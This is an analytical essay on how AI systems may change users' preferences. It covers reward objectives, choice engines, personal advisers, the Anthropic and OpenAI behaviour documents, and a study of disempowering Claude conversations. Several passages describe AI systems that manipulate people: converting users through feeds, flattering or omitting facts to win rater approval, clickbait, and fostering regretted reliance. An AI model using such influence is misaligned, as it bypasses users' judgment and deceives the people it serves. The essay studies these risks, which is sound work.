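*Final reward* scores every step as the user sees it at the end, on the theory that people judge best in retrospect. This gives a system even more incentive to influence her than real-time reward does, because her earlier objections don't count. Converting Bob is now worthwhile even if the system plans only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a chatbot's answers and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. The raters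 judge each answer after reading it, so a chatbot can gain their preference by influencing them as they read, for example by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts.

*Natural shifts reward* uses the preferences the user would have had at each step if the system had done nothing. Unlike initial reward, it allows her preferences to change, but only in ways they would have changed anyway. It still makes Derek a poet, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) adds that the baseline is not neutral, since a user might have drifted toward a political extreme without the system. Sometimes there is no obvious baseline, because a news feed has to show something, just as a cafeteria director has to put something first. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news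 as doing nothing, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

*Constrained real-time reward* maximizes the user's satisfaction at each step but rules out any policy that would alter the natural course of her preferences. This prevents influence by definition, so it would also prevent a tutor from getting a student interested in chemistry.

A *myopic reward* covers only the next step, so a system cannot plan to gain later reward by changing people's preferences. But some influence raises reward immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now, while the reader's loss of trust comes too late to affect a myopic reward. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A longer horizon, however, may reward getting viewers hooked. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. A video service might always pick the next video that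 it predicts will lead to the longest session, and regularly retrain its predictions on the results. It chooses only one video at a time, but their paper shows that under mild assumptions it ends up with the same policy as a service that plans the whole session.

The last objective is the most original. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if the user would score it at least as high as inaction in every cognitive state she could reach. If *V*(π; θ) is the expected total for π as scored in state θ, and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, the condition is

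*V*(π; θ) ≥ *V*(π₀; θ) for every θ

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one for which no other passing policy is better in some states without being worse in others. Carroll and colleagues present this as a generalization of a test that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed for nudges. Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul had asked whether people judge themselves better off after a nudge. Pettigrew objected that an illegitimate nudge can itself lead people to approve of it, so he required them to agree both before and after the nudge.

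The next table shows what each objective recommends for Bob and Derek and for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she has exercised she will be glad of it and want more. All three start in their original states, and the horizon is longer than two steps.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
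| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | Nudge her |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Leave her alone |
| Privileged | Depends on the state chosen | Depends on the state chosen | Depends on the state chosen |
| Final | Convert him | Make him a poet | Nudge her |
| Natural shifts | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Leave her alone |
| Constrained | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |
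| Myopic | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Leave her alone |
| Unambiguously desirable | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |

Apart from privileged reward, only the constrained and unambiguously desirable objectives avoid unwanted influence on both Bob and Derek, and they do so by recommending inaction in every case. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit influence that people would not want or are too cautious to be practical. Too much caution would defeat the purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot, which is to change people. The paper uses tiny examples only to prove that each objective can fail, so they don't show how often these failures would occur with real users.

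Another example in the paper shows a further weakness of unanimous approval. Taylor cannot decide between becoming a cook and a teacher, and an AI system could talk Taylor into either career. The future cook would prefer to have become a cook and the future teacher a teacher, but all the possible Taylors agree that staying undecided is worst. So either push is unambiguously desirable by this standard, and the system may choose between them arbitrarily. Raskoff's student, whose adviser steered her into a career before she had settled what she cared about, was in a similar position. On Raskoff's view, Taylor would lose something by being pushed, even if every possible Taylor approved.

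### Teaching, deceiving and the limits of the scores

Suppose an assistant could persuade Alice to eat better by showing her either a sound study or a fabricated one. Each method takes one step and leaves her with the same new preferences. If she would give the two steps the same scores, all eight objectives treat them identically, because none includes a separate term for how her preferences changed. The constrained objective forbids both steps, and each of the others adds up the same numbers for both.

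Alice's own scores can make a difference, because a reward function covers the system's actions as well as their results. If she hates being lied to, she may score the invented study at −100. But Bob had the same protection. Under real-time reward, she objects only once, and a system that could turn her into someone who doesn't mind being lied to would soon make up the loss.

The general framework is more flexible than the eight objectives because it lets a developer score an entire history of situations, actions and cognitive states however she likes. She could, for example, subtract points for every lie. Carroll and colleagues mention that she could also discourage deception by scoring each step as the user would if the user's beliefs were correct. That would remove the reward for the invented study, but the developer would have to decide which beliefs are correct. They also suggest letting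 reward functions score the change from one cognitive state to another, so that a user could directly specify which kinds of influence she accepts. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, had called for attention to such "preference-change preferences" and distinguished permissible changes from outright manipulation.

This would be an improvement, since people have views about how they want to change, and many would accept being changed by argument but not by hypnosis. But those views can change too. Bob may see his conversion as an awakening once it has happened, so the developer again has to decide whether to ask Bob as he was before it or after it. A score for moving from one state to another also wouldn't show whether the user reasoned her way there. Answering Enoch's question about why someone chose as she did requires knowing what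 happened in between. Some researchers look for this in the conversation itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), for example, uses a rubric to separate distorted values from legitimately developed ones.

Carroll and colleagues argue that the mathematical structure of a case may not be enough to determine which influence is legitimate. Diana's case is mathematically identical to Bob's, with the same scores for her two cognitive states and the same effects for the system's two actions. Yet many people would say that the feed should leave Bob alone and that the trainer should get Diana off the couch. If both judgments are right, no formula based only on the mathematical structure can produce them, because it must give the same answer in both cases.

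The judgment about Diana can be doubted. Carroll and colleagues raise the worry that nudging her is paternalistic, and anyone who thinks the trainer should respect her wish to be left alone can treat the two cases alike. Another objection is that the model leaves out whatever distinguishes them. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might help, but think that in practice developers will find it very hard to include everything relevant and to get people to score it. They seem right about the scoring, but some of the missing facts are fairly easy to identify, such as whether the theories Bob sees are false, whether Diana asked for a trainer, and whether either of them could see what the system was doing. These are facts about the process, and a developer could require a system to respect them without first working out how many points each is worth.

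### The standards of a good assistant

Tan and colleagues, who include Micah Carroll, propose that AI systems should meet the standards appropriate to their role, instead of treating preferences as the target. For a narrow tool, these standards might be no more than accuracy and speed. For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant. Among other things, they say, a good assistant does not presume to be certain of what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision and stays agnostic about which option is best. It recognizes that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, and it lets those values change through acceptable kinds of exploration and reflection, without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people, and may refuse to help her harm them.

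This ideal applies to the process as well as the result. An assistant that talked Taylor into cooking would fall short of it, even if Taylor was pleased. The ideal also fits Enoch's view that what people owe each other depends on their relationship. An AI tutor could aim to change what a student finds interesting, but an AI shopping assistant with the same skills probably should not.

Tan and colleagues think the way developers already train chatbots offers a practical route to such standards. When raters compare two answers, they usually judge which is more helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than which they would like to receive themselves. On this reading, reinforcement learning from human feedback already teaches a model to follow norms. This reading is more favorable than the comparison with final reward, but the two are compatible, because a rater who sincerely tries to judge truthfulness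 can still be swayed by a confident tone.

Under the proposal, a good assistant permits acceptable changes in values and avoids manipulation. The weak point is the word "acceptable", because the disagreement was about which changes are acceptable. Tan and colleagues do not claim to settle this. They think the people affected should negotiate and agree on the standards. For some relationships, these standards could draw on existing norms, such as the long-standing ones about how teachers and doctors may influence people. A single assistant that acts as tutor, confidant and salesperson has no such tradition, and the norms of those roles conflict.

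Tan and colleagues think better information only partly solves the problem of changing preferences. If Alice changes her diet because she has learned something, an assistant can try to serve the preferences she would have with full information. If she takes up an art form and comes to love it, her new preferences are not obviously better informed than her old ones. She has become a somewhat different person, and the assistant needs a standard for how it may contribute to such changes.

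### A limit on influence

*Constructive Alignment* sets out to take the dynamic reward model further. It finds the test of unambiguous desirability too cautious, because it would probably often recommend doing nothing. Since some influence is inevitable, the paper proposes to limit the amount. Its "bounded influence" constraint compares a user's expected preferences under the policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀, and measures the distance *d* between them at each step:

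Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

A policy is admissible only if

Σₜ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B* and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ for every *t*

Here *B* is a budget for influence over the whole period, and δ is a cap that applies at every step. The baseline can be something other than inaction. For an educational system it could be a human tutor, so the system would use up its budget only by changing students in ways or to degrees that a tutor would not. This is a considerable advantage over the constrained objective, which allows no departure from the natural course.

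Suppose we measure a user's interest in long articles on a scale from 0 to 1, and it would stay at 0.6 without a certain video app. The app lowers it to 0.5, then 0.4, then 0.3. The distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.6, so a budget of 0.5 would rule out the third step. If the app instead lowered her interest to 0.5 and then stopped influencing her, but her interest stayed there, the distance of 0.1 would count again at every step, and the total would exceed the same budget after six steps. A lasting change therefore uses far more of the budget than a passing one of the same size. That may be appropriate for an addictive app, but it would also penalize a language course whose effects lasted.

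Another problem is that the cap in *Constructive Alignment* limits how far a user's preferences may be from the baseline at any moment, however slowly they changed, when it is meant to limit the speed of change. Opposite changes can also cancel out, because the formula compares expected preferences. If a feed were equally likely to push a moderate user to the far left or the far right, the average could stay the same, and the formula would then register no influence.

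Designers could fix these details, but the constraint would still measure only how much a person changes, not how. A lie that moved Alice's preferences by 0.1 could pass, while an honest explanation that moved them by 0.5 might fail. *Constructive Alignment* partly makes up for this with a separate constraint, under which the expected error in each belief that feeds into someone's preferences must not increase from one step to the next. The invented study would presumably violate this and the sound one would not, so the two constraints together come closer than any of the eight objectives to distinguishing teaching from deceiving. They would still allow a system to steer people with selected truths, like the hospital that shows patients only the statistics that favor surgery.

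*Constructive Alignment* leaves open how to measure distance, how large the budget should be and which baseline to use, and describes these as partly moral decisions. It also concedes that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's preferences are already on a harmful course, as in addiction. A system that helped a gambler stop wanting to gamble might need to exceed any budget reasonable for a news feed, and if he had asked for that help, the size of the change would measure the system's success.

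## Personal AI advisers and the choice between a present and an aspirational self

A gambler who asks an AI system to help him stop wants it to serve the person he hopes to become rather than his present desire to place another bet. Many people have milder aspirations, such as saving more or eating less meat. Helping them requires knowing what they aspire to, and their aspirations may change while the system is helping them.

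Commercial assistants already store some of the information such an adviser would need. ITIF's *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to cover past conversations and users' preferences in 2025, and that Google introduced memory tools for Gemini in 2026. Developers also publish rules for how their assistants should behave, but a rule to respect the user's values does not specify whether the assistant should respect her earlier or current values when they have changed.

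### The Anchoring Problem

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, compares two kinds of AI adviser. A generic adviser reasons from a fixed creed, such as utilitarianism or Calvinism, and defends it with the same firmness over time. A personalized adviser tries to help the user live better by her own standards. Lang prefers the personalized kind because people weigh their values differently and because it can adapt as a user's values develop.

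Lang's adviser would collect information about the user through questionnaires, interviews and perhaps her online activity. It would use this to build two models, a "digital duplicate" of the user as she is now and a model of her aspirational self, the person she wants to be. Suppose she asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered her. The adviser would compare the two models and give the answer it predicts will do most to narrow the gap between them. If she aspires to be a strict vegetarian, it would probably suggest declining.

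The aspirational self serves the same purpose as ideal preferences in Thaler and Sunstein's work, but it is the user's own picture of a better self and may not reflect full information or clear thinking. Lang admits that this picture may be incomplete, romanticized or contradictory. The picture also changes, which leads to what he calls the Anchoring Problem. The adviser can "drop anchor" and hold to the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" and adjust to her current values or aspirations. Dropping anchor resembles maximizing initial reward, while deferring to the aspirational self resembles maximizing privileged reward with a privileged state that keeps changing.

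### A savings goal and a new career

Suppose Hannah, an accountant, takes home $5,000 a month and tells her adviser to hold her to saving $2,000 of it until she has $120,000. After 18 months she has $36,000 and needs another three and a half years to reach her goal. Then she says she wants to become a teacher. She couldn't save during two years of training and could save about $1,000 a month afterward, so reaching her goal would take another nine years instead.

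An adviser that drops anchor tells her to stay in accounting until she has the money. One that chases the horizon lowers the target and starts on her application, and if she changes her mind after a discouraging visit to a school, it changes with her. Hannah may also say that the savings goal does not express what she cares about. Lang gives three possible explanations when a user disowns a value in this way:

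- The adviser's model was wrong. Hannah may have wanted only to feel secure and copied the figure of $120,000 from a website.
- Her values have changed. Security mattered most to her 18 months ago, and now useful work does.
- She still believes in the goal but is tired of living on $3,000 a month, and a new career gives her a respectable reason to stop saving. This would be akrasia, or weakness of will, which she fails to recognize or does not admit.

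If Hannah says she "never" cared about the goal, that suggests a faulty model, while saying she "no longer" cares suggests a real change. But a person making excuses could say either, so her wording can't rule out akrasia.

To look for better evidence, Lang borrows a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard. In an extrinsic conflict, a person values two things but circumstances prevent her from having both, as when a visitor with one day in a town would enjoy both a hike and a concert. In an intrinsic conflict, the two values oppose each other directly. An aspiring vegetarian, for example, still feels drawn to the taste of meat, even though from her considered point of view it is no reason at all to eat it. Callard thinks that akrasia occurs only in intrinsic conflicts and that deliberation cannot settle them.

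Whether Hannah might be akratic therefore depends on the kind of conflict behind her request. If she values both security and teaching, and they merely compete for the same money, the adviser has no reason to suspect weakness of will and should help her weigh them. If she wants to be frugal and also wants to stop caring what things cost, the conflict may be intrinsic. Lang would then want the adviser to support the view she has endorsed on reflection, but only as a default, because the weaker view may be a new aspiration she can't yet explain. He mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing it is wrong.

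### Reasoning together

Lang concludes that neither dropping anchor nor chasing the horizon works as a general policy, and that an adviser can overcome the problem by "co-reasoning" with the user, in which each has to give the other reasons. The more abrupt, significant and poorly motivated a change seems, the more explanation the adviser asks for. Hannah would have to give it grounds to believe that her aspirations have changed, but she would not have to prove that teaching is better than accounting. It might ask when she first thought of teaching, and whether she had wanted to abandon earlier plans when they became difficult and was later glad she kept to them. The adviser never vetoes her choice, and if her answers don't settle whether her aspirations have changed, it leaves its models as they are and waits for more evidence.

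For Lang, this conclusion holds only if the adviser distinguishes real changes from lapses reliably, though not perfectly, and the user remains an active participant. Designers must also build in a theory of how values change. Users can't personalize that theory, because an adviser that let them change its test for accepting revisions to their values would undermine its own authority to accept those revisions.

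Waiting for more evidence favors the user's old values, because the adviser keeps basing its advice on the old models in the meantime. If Hannah's application is due on Friday, waiting in effect holds her to those values. The demand for reasons also favors people who are good at giving them. Someone who can say only that accounting feels dead to her may have changed more deeply than someone with four arguments for teaching. Lang leaves the question of users with little self-insight to future work. He suggests that a feeling of having betrayed oneself points to akrasia and a feeling of estrangement from the old value points to real change, but people who leave a career for good reasons often feel both.

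Lang also warns that users who give a machine too much authority may believe its false claims about them and then make those claims true. Hannah, for example, may withdraw her application because her adviser told her that she tends to quit when things get hard. Lang recommends that advisers make only plainly worded factual claims by default and let users choose a more forceful style. Advertisers, friends and family already influence our values, as he points out, but few of them have a record of everything we have told them over 18 months.

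Sometimes a person has no settled preference for the adviser to detect. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, discusses a person for whom the choice between medicine and philosophy is hard in Chang's sense. An AI system can help her commit herself by prompting her to reflect, or by producing text in which she recognizes a reason she wants to adopt. Villiger thinks that if she simply did what ChatGPT recommended, she would not be acting on a reason of her own.

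An adviser that learns from behavior may not recognize a choice of this kind. Someone who committed herself to tennis over soccer keeps choosing tennis, just as she would if she had always preferred it. Villiger suggests programming systems to flag a choice when the values at stake differ in kind, neither clearly outweighs the other, and the data fit several explanations equally well.

Teaching might also change what Hannah values. A prediction of how much she would like it would then have to be based on how much similar people liked it or on her own feelings about other things. Even a perfect prediction would not determine how much weight to give her present preferences against her future ones. Villiger regards this as a normative question that AI can't answer. Co-reasoning might therefore establish that Hannah has changed her mind without determining whether she should switch careers.

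### Sunstein's choice engines

Sunstein (2024), in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, proposes AI tools called "choice engines" for consumers who lack information or have behavioral biases. Such consumers impose costs, which he calls internalities, on their future selves. For example, a car buyer who looks only at the price may later pay far more for fuel than she saved on the car. A choice engine could estimate what each car would cost her over the years she expects to keep it and list the most suitable one first.

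Sunstein's main safeguard is freedom of choice. Because consumers care about different things, he wants recommendations to be personal and consumers to remain free to reject them. The Regulatory Review's *Harnessing AI to Combat Climate Change* reports his warning that "coarse" engines could repeat the failures of interventions that treat everyone alike. He also calls for legal safeguards, because self-interested designers could use the engines to deceive people or exploit their biases. In *Brave new world?*, Sunstein (2025) adds that the engines may have biases of their own, including some that humans don't share and nobody can anticipate.

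Sunstein allows in the same article that choice engines might "nudge or require" consumers to take account of the costs they impose on others. An engine that required this would no longer leave the choice to the consumer. But he generally holds that engines "authorized or required by law" can improve welfare while preserving autonomy. He repeats this position in *Liberal AI* (2026) and adds that such engines can also respect dignity.

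These safeguards mainly address engines that work badly or serve the wrong people, while Brendan McCord's *Brave New Nudge*, a Cosmos Institute reply to *Liberal AI*, is about engines that work well. McCord argues that they can increase a person's agency, her capacity to get what she wants, while reducing her autonomy, which he takes to be authorship of the standards she uses to judge her options. A choice engine steers her toward what she would choose if she were informed and unbiased, so someone has to decide what counts as a bias. In Hannah's case, the engine could treat her wish to teach as an impulse that threatens her savings, or treat the savings goal as excessive caution. Either way, it would present the result as what she really wants.

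McCord expects the effect to grow because the better the engine's choices are, the more sensible it is to defer to it, and the less practice people get in judging for themselves. He cites a study in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on practice assignments and 17 percent lower on exams they took without it. The study is good evidence that help can interfere with learning a skill, but weaker evidence for his larger claim, since an adult who stops comparing cars may still know what she wants from her life.

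### Koralus on steering at scale

Philipp Koralus, a philosopher whose work the Cosmos Institute has funded, develops a related objection in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*. He thinks people can't just refuse AI advice, because modern life presents more decisions than anyone can handle alone, and people who can't keep up lose their agency. But if AI systems frame every decision, people live by what he calls "autocomplete for life" and lose their autonomy.

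Koralus agrees that nudges aimed at everyone often miss the people who need them. He cites a study in which warning labels on sugary drinks had little effect on people with self-control problems and more effect on people without such problems, who disliked the labels. Sunstein proposes personalizing nudges, but Koralus thinks this makes them harder to hold to account. People can argue in public about a warning that everyone sees, but if an AI system shows it to one person and not to her neighbor, they have no shared experience to discuss. A general notice that the system "may contain nudges" would be of little use, like a cookie banner.

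He also worries about what people stop learning. When employers commonly provided a pension based on final salary, employees could reasonably accept what they got without thinking. That habit became risky once pensions changed and employees had to plan for themselves. A system that made most financial decisions for most people could leave them equally unprepared for the next change. Every nudge also relies on a model of how the world works, and if this system's model were wrong, it would be wrong for all of them at once. People also try to exploit criteria that are set centrally. Companies already sell ways to appear in ChatGPT's answers.

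*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) found that delegating choices to agents based on language models made the choices less distinctive and less diverse. This gives some support to Koralus's concern about collective learning, since a society learns less when fewer people try something unusual. It does not show that any individual lost autonomy, because people who think carefully can also make the same choice.

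The objection is less persuasive against an engine that Hannah chooses and can inspect and switch off. Koralus in effect accepts this, since he directs much of his criticism at central control and asks who would buy an agent that showed them gruesome warnings they disliked. Some people might buy one, just as some gamblers use a button that locks them out of their accounts.

### Systems that ask questions

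As an alternative, Koralus proposes AI systems that work like a good philosophy tutor. The tutor makes sure that a student has considered the main questions about a subject, but doesn't try to convert her to the tutor's own view. A question can change a person's mind and the new view can still be her own, no matter who asked the question. For example, a person who thinks that knowledge is justified true belief may give up that view when someone asks her whether you know the time if you happen to read the correct time from a stopped clock.

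The aim is "erotetic equilibrium" (erotetic means concerning questions). A judgment is in equilibrium if the person would keep it, by her own standards, whichever further questions she considered from an appropriate range. Communities of inquirers work out over time which questions are appropriate. Hannah's decision to teach would be in equilibrium if she would keep it after considering questions about her pension, the daily work of a teacher and her reasons for leaving accounting. The system would succeed if she reached a decision in equilibrium, even one the system did not favor.

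Koralus wants users to own and control these systems, with strong privacy and a competitive market for them. But the market may not work well by itself. In an experiment, *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) found that people would pay more for better recommendations, but only $0.15 more on average for each extra dollar of estimated gain. If people undervalue an algorithm that picks better products for them, they may undervalue one that asks them difficult questions by even more.

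An adviser can also steer Hannah through the questions it asks. It could ask how she would feel at 65 if she ran short of money, or if she had never tried teaching. Both questions are fair, but the one she hears first may affect her answer to the other. Koralus admits that questions can manipulate people, and imagines a hurried customer who usually orders fish and vegetables from a delivery service. When the app asks, "Have you seen what's most popular today in your area?", she orders something popular for fear of missing out, a motive she would reject on reflection.

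He responds that the system must aim to support the user's own search for equilibrium. But he also says the tutor's own view guides which questions the student explores. Lang similarly doubts that any "Socratic" AI could be fully open about values, because something has to determine which questions it asks. A practical test would be whether the adviser also asks questions that count against its own prediction.

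Some users may not want a dialogue. Sunstein (2017) warns in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic* that making people choose when they would rather not can compromise their autonomy. Making Hannah answer questions when she only wants to know which savings account pays the most interest could do the same. Koralus accepts that endless questions lead to paralysis. He asks only that people respond to questions that do arise, and he thinks they can arrange their surroundings so that their easiest choices are ones they would keep on reflection. For example, someone who stocks her fridge carefully can eat whatever is in it without further deliberation.

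Koralus's fridge example puts him closer to Sunstein than he seems to intend. The owner doesn't deliberate when she opens the door, and her choice is sound because it *would* survive questioning. A choice engine could stock a fridge so that her choices met the same standard. Koralus can reply that she stocked it herself, so her earlier thinking helps explain her choice of dinner, as it does with other self-nudges.

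### Competence and authentic values

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) divide autonomy within a particular area of life or work, such as medicine or investing, into skilled competence and authentic value formation. Skilled competence is the ability to make informed judgments in that area, and authentic value formation is the ability to develop values of one's own in it. Hannah needs competence to judge whether she can afford to retrain, and authentic values to judge whether retraining is worth having a smaller fund.

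AI can reduce competence immediately, because it rarely signals when it is likely to be wrong and users can't tell when to check it. It can also reduce competence gradually. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers, and about how to work without AI, as they relied on it more. Buijsman and colleagues don't regard every lost skill as a problem, since few people miss the mental arithmetic that calculators replaced.

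They worry more about unnoticed changes in values. They argue that a person must at least be able to notice such a change, or she can't judge whether it fits who she is. In one experiment they cite, people wrote about social media with an assistant biased for or against it, and their opinions moved toward the assistant's. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and only 30 percent when it contradicted that opinion. If Hannah's adviser had gently favored caution for 18 months, she might now think the caution was her own.

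Buijsman and colleagues propose five measures:

- Warnings tell the user when a particular output may be unreliable, for example because her case is unlike the system's training data.
- Separate roles keep people from merely correcting the AI's work. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system read the scans independently, and patients had further tests if either found something suspicious. This detected more cancers with less work than the usual two radiologists.
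- Regular practice without AI preserves skills, as pilots' training does.
- "Positive friction" slows the user down at chosen points so that she notices what she is doing and why.
- Adaptive systems adjust to the user's values, so that she doesn't drift toward theirs.

The screening trial tested separate roles directly, but Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether warnings and friction help. Adaptive systems bring back the Anchoring Problem, because it is unclear whether an adviser should adapt to the values Hannah had 18 months ago or those she has today. Friction could help if the adviser prompted her to confirm a change in her goals before acting on it.

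### Protecting outcomes, deliberation or both

The proposals differ in what they mainly protect, and the five measures in *Autonomy by Design* do not all fall on the same side.

| Proposal | Mainly protects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choice engines | Outcomes | They can succeed even if the user accepts every recommendation without thinking |
| Systems that ask questions | Deliberation | They can succeed even if the user reaches a conclusion they did not predict |
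| Co-reasoning | Both | It tries to bring her closer to her aspirations through reasons she accepts |
| Warnings and separate roles | Both | They catch errors and keep people using their own judgment |
| Practice and friction | Deliberation | They preserve her ability to decide and to notice what she values |
| Adaptive systems | Outcomes | They fit advice to her values without requiring her to examine them |

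Proposals that try to protect both need a rule for when the two conflict. Suppose Hannah answers every question and decides to teach, but her adviser still predicts that she will regret it. A choice engine that acted on this prediction would keep listing accounting jobs first, though she could scroll past them. Lang's adviser could tell her that it is still skeptical and explain why, but it would have to leave the decision to her. If it concluded from her reasons that her aspirations had changed, it would also have to start helping her become a teacher.

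## General-purpose assistants, their written rules and their effects in use

Hannah could also discuss her plan to become a teacher with a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, which writes code and drafts letters as well as giving advice. Its developer has to decide in advance, for all users, how far the assistant should go along with what they ask. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish long documents describing how their models should behave. Researchers have also begun to measure how assistants affect their users.

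### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. Most of it explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and it sets firm rules only for a few high-stakes matters. Under the constitution, if a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude may voice its concerns but should then fix the bug her way. Claude should also care about both the immediate and long-term interests of users.

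Under Anthropic's rule, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can write it for her, but someone who wants to improve her own skills needs a different kind of help. Anthropic also tells Claude not to manipulate people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

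OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, but OpenAI does not want them to decide which instructions deserve to be followed. In an earlier explanation of its approach, OpenAI wrote that training models to make that decision would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

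*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the passage closest to the dispute about preferences, in which OpenAI describes two dangers. A model that follows instructions only literally, or aims at immediate approval, fails people in cases they did not foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI gives the example of a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help her think about it, but it should not treat its prediction "as a decision the user has already made".

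The table sorts these rules by what they mainly protect. An instruction counts here as an initial preference, because the user has it before the assistant responds.

| Rule | Mainly protects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude may object, but respects the user's decision | Initial preferences | What she asked for prevails over Claude's opinion of it |
| Anthropic: reliance is acceptable if she would endorse it on reflection | Ideal preferences | The test is a judgment she may never have made |
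| Anthropic: Claude weighs her long-term interests | Ideal preferences | She may be neglecting them now |
| Anthropic: no influence that bypasses rational agency | Deliberation | The rule restricts how Claude may change her mind, whatever the result |
| OpenAI: a predicted decision is not a decision | Initial preferences | Her instruction stands until she changes it |
| OpenAI: the model raises what she might regret overlooking | Deliberation | She does the reconsidering herself |
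| OpenAI: the model strengthens people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves | Deliberation | The aim is an ability, not a particular choice |

Some of these classifications are debatable. To decide whether to mention regret, OpenAI's model has to estimate the user's ideal preferences, meaning what she would want if she were calmer. The model uses that estimate to choose what to bring up, but the user decides what happens to the email. This division of labor is sensible and resembles Lang's co-reasoning. A choice engine, by contrast, can put its estimate of her ideal preference at the top of the list without discussing it.

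OpenAI applies a similar idea to flattery. A user can explicitly ask for a one-sided answer, such as a partisan speech, but Newsroom America reports that the model should not infer that she wants one from what it thinks she would like to hear. This rule protects her deliberation from her wish for agreement.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, and thinks the contrast has widened. His main criticism of the revised Model Spec is that many of its new examples have answers that every relevant value supports, so they don't show a model what to do when the values conflict. The angry email example is fairly easy because a one-sentence warning barely inconveniences the user. It would be harder if the user had told the assistant a month earlier never to let her write to her brother in anger, and now insisted that this time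 was different. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes, so the rules are at best partial evidence about what happens to users.

### Distorted beliefs, judgments and actions

*Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma and co-authors at Anthropic and two other institutions, analyzes 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

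They illustrate this with a plan to clear a forest for development. An assistant might lead someone to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland when it shelters endangered species, which distorts her beliefs. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs should override the environment, which distorts her value judgment. Or she might value the forest and know the facts but, short of time, ask the assistant to draft her public comment. If the comment misstates her position, it distorts her action.

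The researchers could not see users' values in a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. They looked for assistants that confirmed dubious beliefs and for users who left moral judgments or personal decisions to them. To protect privacy, one Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and another rated the potential for distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

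Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, which the researchers estimate would be about 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those on health or on society and culture, and less than 1 percent of those on software development, which made up about 40 percent of use.

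The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as users acting on a false belief or saying they regretted following advice. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent, but none of distorted value judgments. They consider these figures a likely lower bound, since someone who regrets a message may never tell the assistant. Finding no distorted value judgments is especially weak evidence that none occurred, because people who don't notice that their values have shifted won't report it.

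The ratings are uncertain. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that always answered "mild" would pass it for every conversation that a human had not rated severe. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. The comparison between relationships and software is probably more reliable than any single percentage because the difference is so large.

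### What users thought of these conversations

In some of the conversations with potential for distorted action, users repeatedly asked what to write to someone they were dating. The assistant wrote out full messages, including emojis, and advised waiting three or four hours before sending them. Users appeared to send them with little or no change and came back for the next one. Some people who sent messages drafted by the assistant later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

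These users got what they asked for, so the exchanges did not violate a standard that protects initial preferences. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, users tended to rate such conversations poorly when they appeared to have acted on the output. A developer that trained a model on immediate ratings would therefore reward some exchanges that people later regret. *Who's in Charge?* also reports that a preference model (a model trained to score answers as people would) sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher, even though it had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses.

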